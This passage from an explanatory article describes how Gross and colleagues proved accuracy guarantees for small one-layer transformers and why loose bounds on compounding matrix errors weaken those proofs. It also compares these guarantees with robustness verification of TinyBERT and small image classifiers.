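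| Assume the worst about all numbers well below the largest | 2²¹, about 2 million | 0.702 |
| Also reduce the QK table to its main pattern plus an error | 2²², about 4 million | 0.675 |
| Also bound that error as cheaply as possible | 2²¹, about 2 million | 0.316 |

The proof with three distinct numbers relies on softmax taking a weighted average. For the sequence 12, 30, 40, 25, the proof uses simpler sequences such as 12, 12, 40, 25 and 30, 30, 40, 25. If the model gets all of these right in the worst order, a mixture of 12 and 30 can't cause an error either.

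The shorter proofs require a gap, typically of one to five, between the largest number and the rest, instead of checking the other numbers one by one. They count every sequence without such a gap as a failure. This requirement alone excludes about 6.9% of sequences for the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. A guarantee of 0.70 therefore means that the model is right on at least 70% of sequences, but the proof doesn't establish whether it is right on the rest.

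A bound on attention also becomes looser when two of its parts contain the same quantity and the worst case of each part is found separately, because that quantity can then take two different values at once. Gross and colleagues moved the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, their guarantee drops from 0.702 to 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

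The proofs also work for longer sequences, where brute force is infeasible. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the proof based on three distinct numbers guaranteed accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

Understanding the head made these short proofs possible. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for models whose QK table was closer to a single pattern, so the bound also measures how well the explanation fits. However, the theorems apply to exact real numbers, while the computer uses rounded ones. Gross and colleagues left that difference to future work. The verified pointer analysis had a comparable gap between its proof and the program that produced its results.

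### Errors that multiply

The proofs that take the least compute fail mainly because small errors compound. The QK table is a product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, $W_Q$, $W_K$, and the key-side embeddings. To save work, a proof can separate the main patterns from the rest of each matrix and bound the product of the remainders without computing it.

In one model, this remainder could change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, measured before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. On that scale, raising the source number by one step changes the score by about 7, so the error is at most about a quarter of a step. Gross and colleagues compared this error with several bounds.

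| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Combine them into two matrices, then bound the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, a proof can show that the head prefers the larger of two numbers only if they differ by at least about 14. The last bound is useless because the numbers only go up to 63. In the same model, bounding the differences one matrix at a time, instead of first combining the matrices into two, cut the guaranteed accuracy from 0.64 to 0.29.

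The bounds are so loose because they assume that the remainder of each matrix lines up with the next in the most harmful way. In the trained model, the remainders mostly cancel, as random numbers would. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random values of the same size, the largest difference was about 1.3. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate, and a proof would then need the full multiplication to make use of the cancellation. As one alternative, they suggest estimating the typical case and giving up worst-case guarantees. The program-analysis tool BDA made a similar trade by sampling paths.

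### How large a model

The largest model in these studies is TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Liu and colleagues ran 140 verification tasks on each of ten models, including TinyBERT, and got tighter bounds than the leading earlier method on most of them. The table shows how much the guarantees differ in scope.

| Study | Largest model | Inputs covered by one proof | What the proof guarantees |
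|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT | one sentence, with the vectors of chosen words moved by up to a fixed distance | the sentiment label stays the same |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | small image classifiers with up to 49 patches | one image, with each pixel changed by up to a fixed amount | the predicted class stays the same |
| Gross and colleagues | one attention head, no MLP layer | every sequence of a given length | a minimum accuracy |

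Guarantees over all inputs thus reach only the one-layer transformers of Gross and colleagues. The version for four numbers has 8,320 parameters, while the Llama model that Prakash and colleagues studied has 70 billion. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and that this depends on whether researchers can explain such models accurately enough.
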